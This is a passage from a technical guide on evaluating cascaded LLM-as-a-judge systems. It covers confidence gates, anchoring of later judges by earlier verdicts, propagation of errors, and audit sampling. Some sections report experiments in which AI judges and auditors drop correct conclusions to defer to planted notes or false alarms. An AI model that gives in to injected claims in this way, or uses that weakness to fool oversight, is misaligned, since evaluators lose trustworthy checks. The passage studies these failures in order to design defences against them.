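Li and colleagues conclude that a confidence gate preserves a strong judge's accuracy, and Rao and Callison-Burch conclude that it adds almost nothing to accuracy. These findings are compatible, and the figures differ partly because the studies use different baselines. Li and colleagues compare a cascade with its own fallback judge, while Rao and Callison-Burch use a stricter baseline, the best judge available. On the 1,610 held-out pairs, where GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each scored 93.0% alone, the cascade led its fallback judge by 0.9 points but the best single judge by only about 0.4. Compared with its own fallback judge, the more lenient baseline, the Decider's cascade on the essay panel led by 17.4 points.

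The tasks also differed. Many of the pairs in Li and colleagues' study have an answer that a judge can work out, such as whether a program runs correctly. JEV tends to be unsure on these pairs, and a model that reasons at length has an advantage over it. When JEV's confidence was below 0.6, GPT-6 was right on 63 of the 96 items that JEV got wrong. In rubric grading, the judge has to guess how a particular group of raters would have applied words like "engaging" or "fluent". The fallback judge helps less there because it can't work out the raters' habits by reasoning more.

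The fallback judges also differed, but this probably explains less. Rao and Callison-Burch did not try top models such as GPT-6 or GPT-5.6 Sol, which might have corrected more of JEV's errors. But the more expensive judges they did try helped only a little, which suggests that the raters' unwritten conventions were the bigger obstacle.

JEV gave its highest confidence, 1, on 2,332 of the items in Li and colleagues' data and was wrong on about 51 of them, according to the benchmark labels. GPT-6 and JEV were both right or both wrong on all but two of the 2,332, so GPT-6 repeated at least 49 of the 51 errors, or about 96%. Rao and Callison-Burch found almost the same rate with other judges and other tasks. Many of the 51 may be labeling mistakes, particularly on HaluEval.

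A gate set at very high confidence is therefore unlikely to lose much accuracy compared with using the strong judge on everything, because the strong judge would usually give the same verdict. For the same reason, the strong judge's agreement is poor evidence that a confident verdict is correct. An evaluator who checks the kept cases with the strong judge would find very few errors and could easily conclude that few exist.

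### Cheaper alternatives to a second judge

Besides using the fallback judge alone, another alternative to a cascade is to spend the same money on using the cheap judge better. In *An Empirical Investigation of Practical LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques on RewardBench 2*, Lail (2026), who works at the company Composo AI, compared escalation with two simple improvements on 1,753 questions, using OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and the smaller GPT-5.4 mini. For each question, the judge scored four answers from 1 to 10, one at a time, and succeeded only if it scored the correct answer higher than the other three.

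The first improvement was to score each answer eight times and average the scores. The second was to add one sentence to the instructions saying what mattered for that kind of question, such as whether the mathematical steps were valid. For escalation, the system relied more on the large model when the small model's eight scores varied more.

| Method | Accuracy | Cost relative to one GPT-5.4 score per answer |
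|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, one score | 71.7% | 1.0 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, average of eight | 79.2% | 1.2 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, average of eight, with the added sentence | 81.5% | 1.2 |
| Mini first, then one to eight GPT-5.4 scores depending on variation | 74.9% | 1.6 |
| GPT-5.4, average of eight | 81.5% | 5.0 |
| GPT-5.4, average of eight, with the added sentence | 83.6% | 5.3 |
| Both models, weighted by variation | 80.2% | 6.1 |

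With a better instruction and repeated scoring, the small model was as accurate as the large model scoring eight times without that instruction, at about a quarter of the cost. Neither form of escalation in the table improved on the simpler methods at a similar price. The weighted combination initially looked better, at 83.2%, but Lail had chosen its settings on the same questions. On new questions, it fell to 80.2%.

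The two escalation results come from only about 340 held-out questions each, so either could be off by four or five points. A more elaborate version, which also added the special instruction and a sample answer with its score, reached 84.8% on a similar number of questions. That is higher than anything in the table, but the sample is too small to show that this version is better.

Escalation was also at a disadvantage here for two reasons. First, variation between repeated scores seems to be a weak signal for deciding when to escalate. In the large model's scores, its correlation with correctness was only −0.13. Second, Lail also tested a conventional gate that replaced the small model's score whenever it varied too much, but applied it to each answer separately. The final choice could then involve comparing scores from different models. Escalating only some of the answers rarely changed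 which one won. Sending all four answers to the large model whenever any of them was in doubt would have been a fairer test of a cascade.

Averaging had an unusual advantage because single whole-number scores often produce ties, and a tie counted as a failure. Averaging eight scores reduced ties from 353 to 77, which probably accounts for a good part of the improvement. A judge that chooses directly between two answers doesn't produce these ties. When Li and colleagues averaged JEV's verdicts over both orders of each pair, its accuracy rose by only 0.8 points.

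Lail's result is therefore weak evidence against gates in general, but it is a good reason to add more rows to the comparison. Once an evaluator has a set of labeled cases with verdicts from both judges, four alternatives are worth scoring next to the cascade:

- the fallback judge on every case, since this shows what the gate itself gains or loses;
- the best single judge, chosen on different cases from those used for the comparison;
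- the cheap judge with a better rubric or repeated scoring, at the same total cost as the cascade;
- random escalation at the same total cost, which shows whether the confidence measure contributes anything.

The comparison with random escalation is easy to overlook. On the 4,850 items in Li and colleagues' study, the gate scored 90.2%, while random escalation at the same cost scored 89.0%. On JudgeBench, where choosing the right cases matters more, the gate scored 92.3% and random escalation scored 89.0%. If a gate can't beat random escalation, its confidence measure is useless for that kind of work, even if the cascade is cheap and fairly accurate overall.

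## Tracing how an early error changes later judgements

If two tiers misjudge the same case, the first may have misled the second, or the case may be hard for both. Hiding the first verdict from the later judge prevents influence, but it doesn't help when both judges would get the case wrong on their own. The errors that JEV and GPT-6 shared were all on cases that were hard for both, but other systems pass an early verdict along or let the first tier shape later judgments in less visible ways.

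### Why hard cases look like influence

Comparing cases that had an early error with cases that didn't does not isolate the error's influence on later judgements, because the cases that cause trouble early are probably harder at every step. *CoCoReviewBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI systems that review research papers, gives figures of this kind for one path through the pipeline behind it. The final adjudication step had an error rate of 31.4% when the earlier steps had no errors and 47.5% when they did.

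An experiment on an early speech translator shows how much difficulty alone can affect later results. In *Estimating Performance of Pipelined Spoken Language Translation Systems*, researchers corrected early errors before running the translation stage. That stage still produced a good translation for only 63.3% of the 188 corrected sentences, compared with 82.5% of the 653 sentences that had no earlier error. Difficulty alone accounts for that 19-point gap, so it could easily account for the 16-point gap in *CoCoReviewBench*.

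In the benchmark, cases with imperfect early steps contributed only 15.7% of the final errors on that path and 3.2% on the other, measured in words. Even if early mistakes caused all of those errors, making every early step perfect would leave most of the final errors in place.

To separate influence from difficulty, an evaluator has to judge the same case twice, once with the early error present and once without it.

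### When the later judge sees the earlier verdict

Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, made this comparison with real first-tier mistakes. Their data came from a system that checks messaging campaigns for compliance. People had labeled 441 samples as compliant, drifting or prohibited, and a small model, Llama-3-8B, had mislabeled 222 of them. GPT-4.1 then judged those 222 with and without the small model's wrong label in its prompt.

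| GPT-4.1's verdict on the 222 errors | Wrong label hidden | Wrong label visible |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 48 | 25 |
| Same wrong label | 146 | 181 |
| The other wrong label | 28 | 16 |

GPT-4.1 repeated 146 of the errors without seeing the earlier label, so hiding the label would not have prevented those. Showing the label added 35 more. About a fifth of the 181 shared errors therefore came from influence and the rest from coincidence. The prompt that showed the label also included an attempt number, but telling GPT-4.1 only that it was judging a revision made almost no difference, so the label is the likely cause of the added errors.

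The researchers also planted wrong labels on the 219 samples that the small model had got right. GPT-4.1's accuracy on these samples fell from 76.3% without a label to 68.5% with the wrong one. It switched to the planted label on 17 (10.2%) of the 167 samples it had originally judged correctly.

Scores have a similar effect. In another experiment, eight judges scored 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5 and were sometimes shown a random "prior score" below the pass mark of 4. Seven gave lower scores when they saw it. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's average fell by 0.71 points and its acceptance rate by 22 percentage points, while Llama-3.1-8B hardly changed. In a closer look at GPT-4.1 on one writing task, a prior score of 1.0 had about the same effect as one of 3.9. This suggests that a first-tier score just below the pass mark could do as much harm as a low one, though the task was chosen because its effect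 was strong, so the result may not hold elsewhere.

*Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an expert's reported verdict sways judges that can check the facts for themselves. Four judges that could run code, query databases and inspect files decided whether an AI agent had completed its task, on about 980 cases with known answers. Each judge ruled on each case three times, and the majority verdict counted. The researchers then ran the judge three more times with a note in the prompt saying that a domain expert had already reviewed the work and reached the opposite conclusion.

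| Judge | Accuracy without the note | Correct verdicts that the note overturned | Wrong verdicts that the note corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.3% | 38% | 65% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 70.5% | 28% | 42% |
| Qwen3-235B | 72.1% | 24% | 46% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74.7% | 11% | 33% |

The most accurate judge was also the easiest to sway. Sonnet's resistance to being swayed may be partly an artifact, because Sonnet produced the work under review in two of the five datasets, including the largest.

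Some of these changes would have happened without the note. There are only two possible verdicts and the note always opposes the judge's first one, so any random change between runs counts as giving in to the note. Taking the majority of three runs reduces this noise but can't eliminate it. The problem matters most for the weakest note tested, whose supposed writer admitted to having "only skimmed this quickly". Judges reversed an average of 11% of correct verdicts after seeing that note, and an unknown share of those reversals were due to chance.

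The judges often had the right evidence. In one case, an agent had to move 200 customer records into a database. Without the note, the judge confirmed that all 200 had arrived and passed the work with 99% confidence. With the note, it confirmed the same 200 records but wrote that it would defer to the expert, and failed the work. A panel of three models classified 67% of Sonnet's harmful reversals and 75% of Opus's as cases of this kind, where the judge reached the right conclusion and then abandoned it. The two smaller judges more often invented a reason or stopped looking early. Asking a judge to investigate more is therefore unlikely to be enough. The two Claude models gave in to the note slightly more often on cases where they took more steps, though hard cases may also take more steps.

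The wording of the note made a large difference. Brown and colleagues gave Sonnet a list of possible mistakes and a note claiming that the work contained them, then counted how many previously unmarked mistakes Sonnet now marked as present. Sonnet marked 80% of them when the note cited a domain expert, 54% when it cited an automated checker and 38% when it cited an earlier AI judge. In a separate comparison, Sonnet marked 62% with "definitely" in the note and 22% with "possibly". If a cascade labels the first verdict as coming from an AI judge, that verdict should therefore influence later judgements less than the figures for the four judges suggest, but probably still a good deal.

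Earlier decisions can sway human judges too. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) analyzed 1,119,191 screenings in England, where two readers examine each mammogram. When the first reader recalled a woman for more tests, the second reader disagreed 38.6% of the time if the first decision was hidden and 33.0% if it was visible. When the first reader did not recall her, visibility made no difference. The influence therefore spread false alarms more than reassurance, and a recall that both readers support often skips the arbitration that could overturn it. This evidence is weaker than an experiment because screening centers chose whether to hide the first decision. Even first readers, who had no earlier decision to see, recalled slightly fewer women when their decision would be hidden from the second reader.

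Verdicts on other cases can also influence a judgement. *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (2026) found that the recorded outcomes of past cases shift a model's decision on a new one. It also cites Temkit, who found that the tone of earlier turns in a conversation changes later judgements of the same item, mostly when the model is uncertain. Escalated cases are the uncertain ones, so a fallback judge should start each in a fresh session.

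### When the earlier tier chooses what the later judge sees

An early error can cause a later one even if the later judge never sees the first verdict. Suppose a first tier sorts chatbot answers by topic and picks a rubric for each. It files an answer about insulin under "creative writing", so a strong judge scores the answer for style and originality. The judge may apply that rubric correctly and still miss a dangerous dose, because the rubric doesn't cover safety.

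Researchers have long studied how early errors affect later decisions in hierarchical classification, where software picks a broad category and then chooses among its subcategories. *A Route Confidence Evaluation Method for Reliable Hierarchical Text Categorization* (2012) describes *blocking*, in which a classifier high in the hierarchy wrongly rejects an item, so the item never reaches the classifiers below. *Zero-Shot Hierarchical Classification on the Common Procurement Vocabulary Taxonomy* (2024) points out that if an item goes down the wrong branch instead, every later choice must also be wrong.

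*HCRE* (2026) measured how early errors affect later choices in a language model that classifies relationships between people, places and things mentioned in different documents. In the paper's error analysis, the basic version chose the wrong top-level category in 65.4% of cases. By the third level, 68.7% of its answers were wrong. Almost all of those had inherited a wrong category from a higher level, and only 0.8% of all cases first went wrong at the third level.

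When the top-level category was right, the second-level choice was right in about 93% of cases. A team that tested the later levels separately would therefore see excellent results, even though the whole system failed on more than two-thirds of cases.

A summary can do the same damage as a wrong category. *The Hallucination Snowball* (2026) examined a chain of AI agents that write financial analysis, each of which receives only the previous agent's text. With no checks, 60.7% of planted or invented claims survived to the end. Checking the final text reduced this only to 58.4%, because rewriting had removed the details that a checker would need. The share of errors that passed a handover in a form later checks couldn't catch rose from 24.6% early in the chain to 89.3% at the last handover. Even a strong judge at the end of such a chain lacks much of the evidence it needs, so a check belongs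 before the first rewrite.

The size of the effect varies widely between systems. *Project MOSLA* (2024) used software to divide recordings of language learners into utterances and then transcribe them. Every transcript depends on where the utterance begins and ends, and the software's mistakes in dividing the recordings raised the transcriber's character error rate by about 10 percentage points on average, compared with utterances that people had marked out. *A large-scale pipeline for LLM-assisted corpus annotation* (2025) describes a two-step system for labeling uses of the English verb "consider". The first step wrongly sent nine of 1,428 lines on to the second, but these errors didn't affect how other lines were labeled. Correcting them and a few errors from the second step changed the final proportions by at most 0.11 percentage points.

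The shortlists described earlier carry the same risk, because the final judge can't choose an answer that they leave out.

### When early verdicts become training data

Early errors take longest to affect later judgements when they spread through training. A team may use its cascade's verdicts as labels for a new first tier, or as rewards for the chatbot under evaluation, and an error in one verdict can then affect thousands of later ones.

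*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju et al., 2017) uses bail decisions to describe the underlying difficulty. The court learns whether a defendant would return for trial only if the judge releases them. The judge's earlier decisions determine which outcomes are recorded, so those outcomes are not a random sample. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) discusses new statistical methods for this problem in evaluations of AI systems.

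If a team trains the next version of a cascade's first tier only on the cases that the current one escalated, the training data won't include corrections of its confident mistakes. Adding the cases it decided itself, with its verdicts as labels, teaches the new version to repeat those mistakes. Suppose a safety screen doesn't recognize threats written in a new slang and clears 1,000 of them. The next version trains on 1,000 threats marked "harmless", becomes more confident that such messages are safe, and is even less likely to escalate them.

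Rewards also change the cases that arrive later. A chatbot trained on a judge's verdicts learns to write whatever that judge overrates, so an error that was rare at first becomes common.

*Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes a chatbot trained on verdicts from a confidence gate. The first tier was a reward model, a small model trained on about 6,800 pairs of answers to predict which one people prefer. The fallback judge was DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before it answers. During training, the chatbot wrote four answers to each prompt. The system compared them in pairs and rewarded each answer based on how it compared with the other three.

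Unlike most gates, theirs does not depend on how close the two answers are. The reward model calculates a raw preference score and an uncertainty figure, *u*, which starts at 1 and is higher for pairs that are less like its training pairs. The system divides the raw score by *u* and sends the pair to DeepSeek-R1 if *u* is above a threshold. This is meant to escalate pairs that are unfamiliar to the first tier rather than pairs on which people disagree.

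On RM-Bench, the reward model alone scored 68.0%. Sending 44% of pairs to DeepSeek-R1 raised accuracy to 81.9%, compared with 77.1% when the same number of pairs were chosen at random. DeepSeek-R1 alone scored 88.1%.

On the hardest RM-Bench pairs, where style favors the worse answer, the reward model scored 44.9%, below chance. Escalating some pairs to DeepSeek-R1 raised the score to 65.3%, but DeepSeek-R1 scored 78.9% when it judged every pair. The 13.6-point gap comes entirely from the pairs that weren't escalated, where the reward model's verdict stood. Using those verdicts as rewards would train a chatbot to value style over substance.

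Xu and colleagues trained better chatbots when the gate sent uncertain pairs to the stronger judge. The scores below are win rates on two tests of general helpfulness.

| Verdicts used in training | Pairs sent to DeepSeek-R1 | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2.0, adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model only | 0% | 28.1% | 25.4% |
| Random pairs escalated | 17.5% | 28.5% | 26.0% |
| Uncertain pairs escalated | 18.3% | 29.8% | 26.5% |

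The differences are small, and repeating the training might change the order. The experiment also lacks the most relevant comparison, a chatbot trained only on DeepSeek-R1's verdicts. Without it, we can't tell how much the errors in the other 82% of verdicts worsened the chatbot's performance.

### A test with planted errors

An evaluator can measure the first kind of influence directly by planting errors. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) uses the same design for software agents. It compares a clean run of a task with a run that has a wrong value planted in the agent's request to a tool. For a cascade, the test has five steps.

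1. Draw a random sample of escalated cases and obtain trusted labels for them.
2. Have the later judge rule on each case without the first-tier verdict.
3. Write a wrong verdict for every case in the first tier's usual format, with a typical confidence figure. If the later judge normally sees reasons, include a plausible one. Then run the judge again in a new session.
4. Repeat step 3 with the correct verdict.
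5. Subtract the error rate in step 2 from the error rates in steps 3 and 4.

When the first tier makes its own mistakes, hard cases are overrepresented among the errors. Planting an error in every case prevents this.

Suppose the sample has 400 cases. These numbers are invented.

| 400 cases | Verdict hidden | Wrong verdict visible | Correct verdict visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later judge's errors | 40 | 76 | 24 |
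| Error rate | 10% | 19% | 6% |

Seeing a wrong verdict raises the later judge's error rate by 9 percentage points. If 44 of 400 cases went from right to wrong and eight went from wrong to right, the 95% interval is about 5.6 to 12.4 points, so the influence is unlikely to be due to chance. With 100 cases in the same proportions, the interval would be about 2 to 16 points. That would still exclude zero, but it would be too wide to estimate the size of the influence precisely.

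This difference is better to report than the share of correct verdicts that changed, which is 44 of 360, or 12.2%. A slightly random judge will change some verdicts even if it sees nothing new. Those changes add to the share, but they cancel in the difference if as many go from wrong to right as from right to wrong.

Seeing a correct first-tier verdict lowers the later judge's error rate by 4 points, while seeing a wrong one raises it by 9, so hiding verdicts prevents some errors and causes others. If the first tier is wrong on 30% of escalated cases, showing its verdicts adds 0.3 × 9 = 2.7 points of error and removes 0.7 × 4 = 2.8, so the two effects nearly cancel. If the first tier is wrong on 40%, showing them adds 1.2 points overall.

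This last calculation assumes that the first tier's mistakes fall on average cases, but they usually fall on harder ones, where the later judge may be easier to mislead. The evaluator should therefore also run the later judge with the first tier's real verdicts visible, to find out whether their influence improves the cascade's results. The planted errors only show whether that influence exists and how strong it is.

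The effect of an early error also depends on its direction, so the evaluator should calculate separate results for false passes and false failures. Brown and colleagues found that a false claim of failure overturned more correct verdicts than a false claim of success on four of their five datasets. On file-management tasks, the rates were 50% for false claims of failure and 18% for false claims of success. The pattern reversed on SWE-bench Verified, with 21% for false claims of failure and 36% for false claims of success.

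The same test works for a category or a summary. The evaluator gives the later judge a wrong rubric for some cases, or a summary with a key fact removed, and compares the results with those from the correct version. The effect on training is harder to test because it requires training two models, one on the cascade's verdicts and the other on trusted labels for the same cases.

### Choosing a remedy

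The simplest way to keep an earlier verdict from influencing a judge is to hide it, which requires no extra computation and shortens the prompt. Warning the judge is less reliable. Brown and colleagues told Sonnet that prior reviews might be wrong and that it should reach its own conclusion. The share of correct verdicts that a false note overturned fell from 18% to 5%, but the share of wrong verdicts that an accurate note corrected also fell, from 30% to 12%. The researchers wrote the warning knowing what kind of note the judge would see, so it might work less well against other kinds.

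Kapetanovic and colleagues had mixed results with a similar warning. Once warned, GPT-4.1 was as accurate on the compliance data with the wrong label as without it, but on a scoring task the warning didn't reduce the effect. Asking the judge to reason step by step used 18% more tokens on the scoring task and made the effect worse.

Hiding the first verdict also removes useful information, and how much depends on the two judges. Suppose GPT-6 had seen JEV's verdicts on JudgeBench and deferred to them as often as Opus 4.7 deferred to the expert's note. On the pairs where only one of the two judges was right, GPT-6 would have lost about 23 correct verdicts and gained about six. On RewardBench, where the two judges were more evenly matched, it would have gained about 39 and lost 21 at the same rates. These are rough illustrations, since the rates come from another judge and other tasks, and many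 RewardBench labels are doubtful. But they suggest hiding the first verdict by default when the fallback judge is clearly better.

A designer can keep some of the information by having the later judge rule before seeing the earlier verdict, then comparing the two. English breast screening works this way when the second reader is blinded, and disagreements go to arbitration. In the data from Cooper and colleagues, the readers disagreed on 3.57% of women when the second was blinded and 3.37% when not, so blinding would add only about two arbitrations per 1,000 women. It would add far more in a cascade, because the gate escalates the cases the first tier most often gets wrong, and a third judge would have to settle many disagreements. Blinding also has to be enforced. According to *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening*, reporting systems in the United Kingdom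 let second readers unblind themselves.

Another compromise is to pass on a question instead of a verdict. In the experiment on wording, Sonnet marked 22% to 24% of the possible mistakes it had previously left unmarked when given a note to verify them, compared with 46% to 65% when given a note that they were present. "Check whether the link works" is therefore safer than "the link is broken", and it still directs the judge to the right place.

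If the first tier writes summaries or picks excerpts, its errors can reach the later judge even when its verdict is hidden, so the later judge needs the original material. This adds reading to every escalated case and can eliminate much of the saving if the documents are long. Giving the judge the summary along with a way to open the source reduces the reading. But if nothing in the summary points to an omission, the judge has no reason to open the source, so the full source should be the default for serious decisions.

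A later judge can correct a wrong category only if it is allowed to change it. In *HCRE*, a verification step after each choice reduced the share of third-level answers that inherited a wrong category from 67.9% to 31.1%. Verification takes extra model calls, and a judge that changes the category has to start again with the new rubric. A designer can limit this extra work by verifying only the first choice, where most of the damage occurred. At a minimum, the later judge should be able to answer "this rubric doesn't fit" instead of returning a score.

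If the team plans to train on the labels, it should record which tier produced each one so that nobody mistakes a first-tier verdict for a trusted one. Discarding the cases that the first tier didn't escalate wouldn't solve the problem, because only doubtful cases would remain. The team needs trusted labels for some of the cases that the first tier was sure about.

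## Measuring the errors that the gate hides

A cascade's own records can't supply those labels, because later tiers review only the cases that earlier tiers escalate. Teams often judge a first tier by its overturn rate, which is the share of its escalated verdicts that the next tier reverses. This rate can be a poor estimate of the error rate among the cases the first tier keeps. Suppose the fallback judge in the 1,000-case example overturned 90 of the 300 verdicts it received. Applying that 30% to the 700 kept cases would predict 210 hidden errors, but there are 35.

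With a screening gate, the overturn rate measures false flags, not the harmful outputs that the screen misses. In the example of 10,000 chatbot outputs, the judge reads 640 flagged outputs and clears 505 of them, so it overturns 79% of the flags. A manager who saw that figure might decide that the screen flags too much and set it to flag less. The judge would then have less to read and the overturn rate would probably fall, but the screen would miss more than the 50 harmful outputs it already misses.

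### Verification bias

Medical researchers face the same problem when they evaluate screening tests. The definitive test, such as a biopsy, is often invasive or expensive, so doctors give it mainly to patients with an abnormal screening result. If researchers calculate the screening test's accuracy from those patients alone, their estimate has *verification bias*.

In *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, Cronin and Vickers (2008) illustrate it with an invented cancer screening program for 500 people.

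| | Screened | Had a biopsy | Biopsy found cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal scan | 100 | 75 | 50 |
| Normal scan | 400 | 40 | 5 |

Biopsies found 55 cancers, 50 of them in patients with abnormal scans, which gives the scan an apparent recall of 91%. But 360 people with normal scans never had a biopsy. Begg and Greenes (1983) proposed a correction that applies the cancer rate among biopsied patients to everyone with the same scan result. Biopsies found cancer in 50 of 75 patients with abnormal scans, which implies about 67 cancers among all 100 people with that result. They found cancer in 5 of 40 patients with normal scans, which implies 50 among all 400. By this estimate, the scan caught 67 of 117 cancers, or 57%. The correction also raises the scan's *specificity*, the share of healthy people with a normal scan, from 58% to 91%.

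This problem is most extreme with a screening gate, because no later tier reads any unflagged case. The second row of the table would have no biopsies, so the correction would have no rate to apply. The evaluator needs trusted labels for some of the unflagged cases before any formula can help.

The correction also assumes that the choice of whom to test depends only on recorded information, and the basic version assumes it depends only on the scan result. Suppose doctors chose those 40 people with normal scans because cancer ran in their families. The other 360 would have a lower cancer rate than the 40, and the corrected recall of 57% would be too low. If the doctors had recorded family history, researchers could fix this by applying the correction separately to people with and without it, but they couldn't correct for a choice based on an unrecorded hunch.

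*Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* points out that such referrals also distort the test's predictive values, the chances that a positive or a negative result is right. Predictive values remain unbiased when referral depends only on the test result. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* extends the correction to three screening tests that together determine who gets the definitive test, much like a cascade with several checks.

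AI evaluators have the same problem when their labels come from complaints or from cases that looked odd to someone. Suppose users complain about 20 of the 9,360 unflagged outputs, and 10 of those 20 are harmful. Extending the 50% rate to all unflagged outputs gives 4,680 harmful ones, and treating every unreviewed output as harmless gives 10, but the true number is 50. *Quantifying and Auditing LLM Evaluation via Positive–Unlabeled Learning* (2026) warns that treating unreviewed outputs as harmless causes severe bias when people review only selected outputs.

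When a review finds many errors among flagged cases, the error rate may not be as high in the rest. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) describes a check of the official answers in cybersecurity benchmarks. The researchers flagged questions on which at least half of the tested models chose the same unofficial answer, then had GPT-5.4 check those questions against authoritative sources. It judged the official answer to be wrong on 23.8% of them. The researchers did not apply that rate to the whole benchmarks, because they had checked only questions on which many models disagreed with the official answer.

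### Drawing and weighting an audit sample

Evaluators of AI judges have an advantage over doctors, because a trusted judge can reread any kept case without harming anyone. They can therefore pick an *audit sample* at random and know each case's exact chance of being picked.

1. **List every kept case.** Record its verdict, its confidence and the tier that settled it. Exclude nothing because it looks easy.
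2. **Give each case a selection probability above zero.** It can be the same for all cases, but it has to be fixed before anyone sees the trusted labels. Store it with the case.
3. **Let software make the draw.** A person who picks "typical" cases brings back the unrecorded hunch.
4. **Have a trusted judge label the sample blind.** The judge should not see the first verdict, its confidence or whether the system escalated the case. Mixing in some escalated cases stops the judge from assuming that everything in the batch is easy.
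5. **Compare and weight.** Mark each kept verdict right or wrong, then count each error as 1 divided by the case's selection probability.
6. **Report the estimate with its range.** If the judge couldn't decide some cases, calculate the result twice, counting them first as correct and then as errors.

Blinding matters even if the auditor is an AI model that has been told to be neutral. *Audit Without Verification* (2026) tested an AI auditor that had to decide whether an agent in a chain had caused a defect. The prompt said that there might be no defect and that the auditor could report none. In chains of Claude agents, the auditor still blamed an agent in 62.6% of the clean episodes in which an agent had raised a false alarm, compared with 40.4% of the episodes with a real defect. If no agent had raised a concern, the auditor almost never raised one itself. Kept cases are those on which no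 earlier tier raised a concern, so an auditor that follows the record could miss most hidden errors.

The same trusted judge should also label both kept and escalated cases. Giving different groups different definitive tests is a known problem in medicine, called *differential verification*. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* explains that using a better reference test for positive results than for negative ones makes both recall and specificity look too high. A company would make the same mistake if it had experts reread flagged outputs and a cheap model reread unflagged ones.

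The estimate of the number of hidden errors is

*H* = Σ *e*ᵢ/πᵢ,

where the sum covers the audited cases, πᵢ is the probability that case *i* had of entering the sample, and *e*ᵢ is 1 if its kept verdict was wrong and 0 if it was right. Statisticians call this inverse-probability weighting. Suppose a wrong verdict had a 10% chance of selection. It adds 10 to the total one time in ten and nothing otherwise, so on average it adds 1, which is what it should count for. The estimate is therefore unbiased even if the first tier's confidence is useless, as long as every probability is known and above zero.

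The Begg–Greenes correction uses the same arithmetic with probabilities estimated afterwards. Doctors biopsied 40 of the 400 people with normal scans, so each of the five cancers they found counts as ten.

### The two examples, audited

In the 10,000-output example, a 10% audit covers 936 of the 9,360 unflagged outputs. It should find about five of the 50 missed harmful ones. Each counts as ten because the audit samples one in ten outputs, so the estimate is about 50.

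That estimate is rough, because finding five harmful outputs in a sample of 936 is consistent, at 95% confidence, with about 16 to 116 among all the unflagged outputs. If the 135 confirmed outputs were all the harmful outputs the screen caught, its recall would be about 73%, with a range of 54% to 89%. To find 25 missed outputs instead of five, the company would have to label about 4,700 outputs, half of those the screen cleared.

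The audit should also cover the 505 flagged outputs that the judge cleared, because 15 of them are harmful. The judge is the last tier, so no later tier reviews these errors either. A random sample of 101, or one in five, should find about three of them, and each counts as five in the estimate.

In the 1,000-case example, an evaluator draws 100 of the 700 kept cases and finds five wrong verdicts. Each counts as seven, which gives an estimate of 35 hidden errors, with an exact binomial range of roughly 11 to 79. The expert found another 30 errors by rereading every escalated case. That brings the estimated total to 65 errors, with a range of about 41 to 109, so the cascade's accuracy is between about 89% and 96%.

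An audit this small can still detect a serious decline in the first tier's accuracy. If 105 of its 700 kept verdicts were wrong, a sample of 100 would contain 15 errors on average, and the chance of finding five or fewer would be less than one in 600.

If the audit finds no errors in 100 cases, there are probably no more than about 20 hidden errors among the 700, because zero errors in *n* random cases puts the rate below roughly 3/*n* at 95% confidence. This result is strong evidence against 35 hidden errors, since a sample of 100 would miss all of them less than 1% of the time. It doesn't rule out 14, because the sample would miss all of those about 11% of the time. It is also weak evidence about small groups. If the system kept only seven cases in Welsh, the sample has about a one in three chance of containing none of them.

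For rare harms, 100 cases are far too few. In the 10,000-output example, a random sample of 100 unflagged outputs would contain no harmful ones about 59% of the time. Ruling out a miss rate of 0.5% requires labeling about 600 unflagged outputs and finding none harmful.

Cronin and Vickers found that medical corrections are unreliable for the same reason, since a good screening test leaves few missed cases to count. In their example, the corrected recall is 77% if the 40 biopsies of people with normal scans find two cancers, 87% if they find one and 100% if they find none. They also cite a study by Dannecker and colleagues, which found no missed cases and reported a corrected recall of 100% for a self-administered test related to cervical cancer. One missed case would have lowered it to 70%. By contrast, a heart-scan study by Miller and colleagues found 32 missed cases and reported a recall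 of 65%. Finding 25 or 40 instead would have changed that by only three percentage points.

Any report of a cascade's recall should give the number of missed cases used to estimate it, because an estimate based on zero or one missed case is close to a guess.

### Spending more labels where errors are likely

When errors are rare, uniform sampling is wasteful because most labels only confirm correct verdicts. An evaluator can improve on it by sampling doubtful cases more often, as long as the weights account for the unequal sampling rates.

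Suppose the 936 unflagged outputs closest to the screen's threshold contain 40 of the 50 missed harmful ones, and the other 8,424 contain ten. The error rate near the threshold is then 36 times the rate among the rest. *Active Statistical Inference* (Zrnic and Candès, 2024) shows that the best selection probability is proportional to the square root of the expected squared error. For right-or-wrong verdicts, the expected squared error is the chance of being wrong, so outputs near the threshold should be six times as likely to be selected as the others.

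| | Outputs | Missed harm | Selection probability | Labels | Expected finds | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near the threshold | 936 | 40 | 40% | 374 | 16 | 2.5 |
| All others | 8,424 | 10 | 6.7% | 562 | 0.7 | 15 |

The weighted total is still 50 on average. Its standard error is about 14, compared with 21 for a uniform sample of the same size. Uniform sampling would need twice as many labels to do as well. Without the weights, the estimate would be far too high, because the sample contains about 17 harmful outputs in 936, and applying that rate to all 9,360 would give 167.

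Nobody knows these error rates in advance, so the probabilities have to come from the first tier's confidence or from earlier audits. A bad guess doesn't bias the estimate as long as every case has some chance of selection, but it can make the estimate very unstable. If a case gets a 0.1% chance because the first tier had high confidence in its verdict, an error there adds 1,000 to the estimated total. If such cases have no chance of selection, the audit will miss all the confident errors, which are the most important ones to find.

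Zrnic and Candès solve this by mixing the confidence-based probabilities with a uniform one:

π = (1 − τ) × π(confidence) + τ × π(uniform).

Here τ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much of the uniform rule to use. The default is 0.5 when labels arrive one at a time. With that setting and a budget of 10%, every case has at least a 5% chance of selection, so no single error can count as more than 20 errors.

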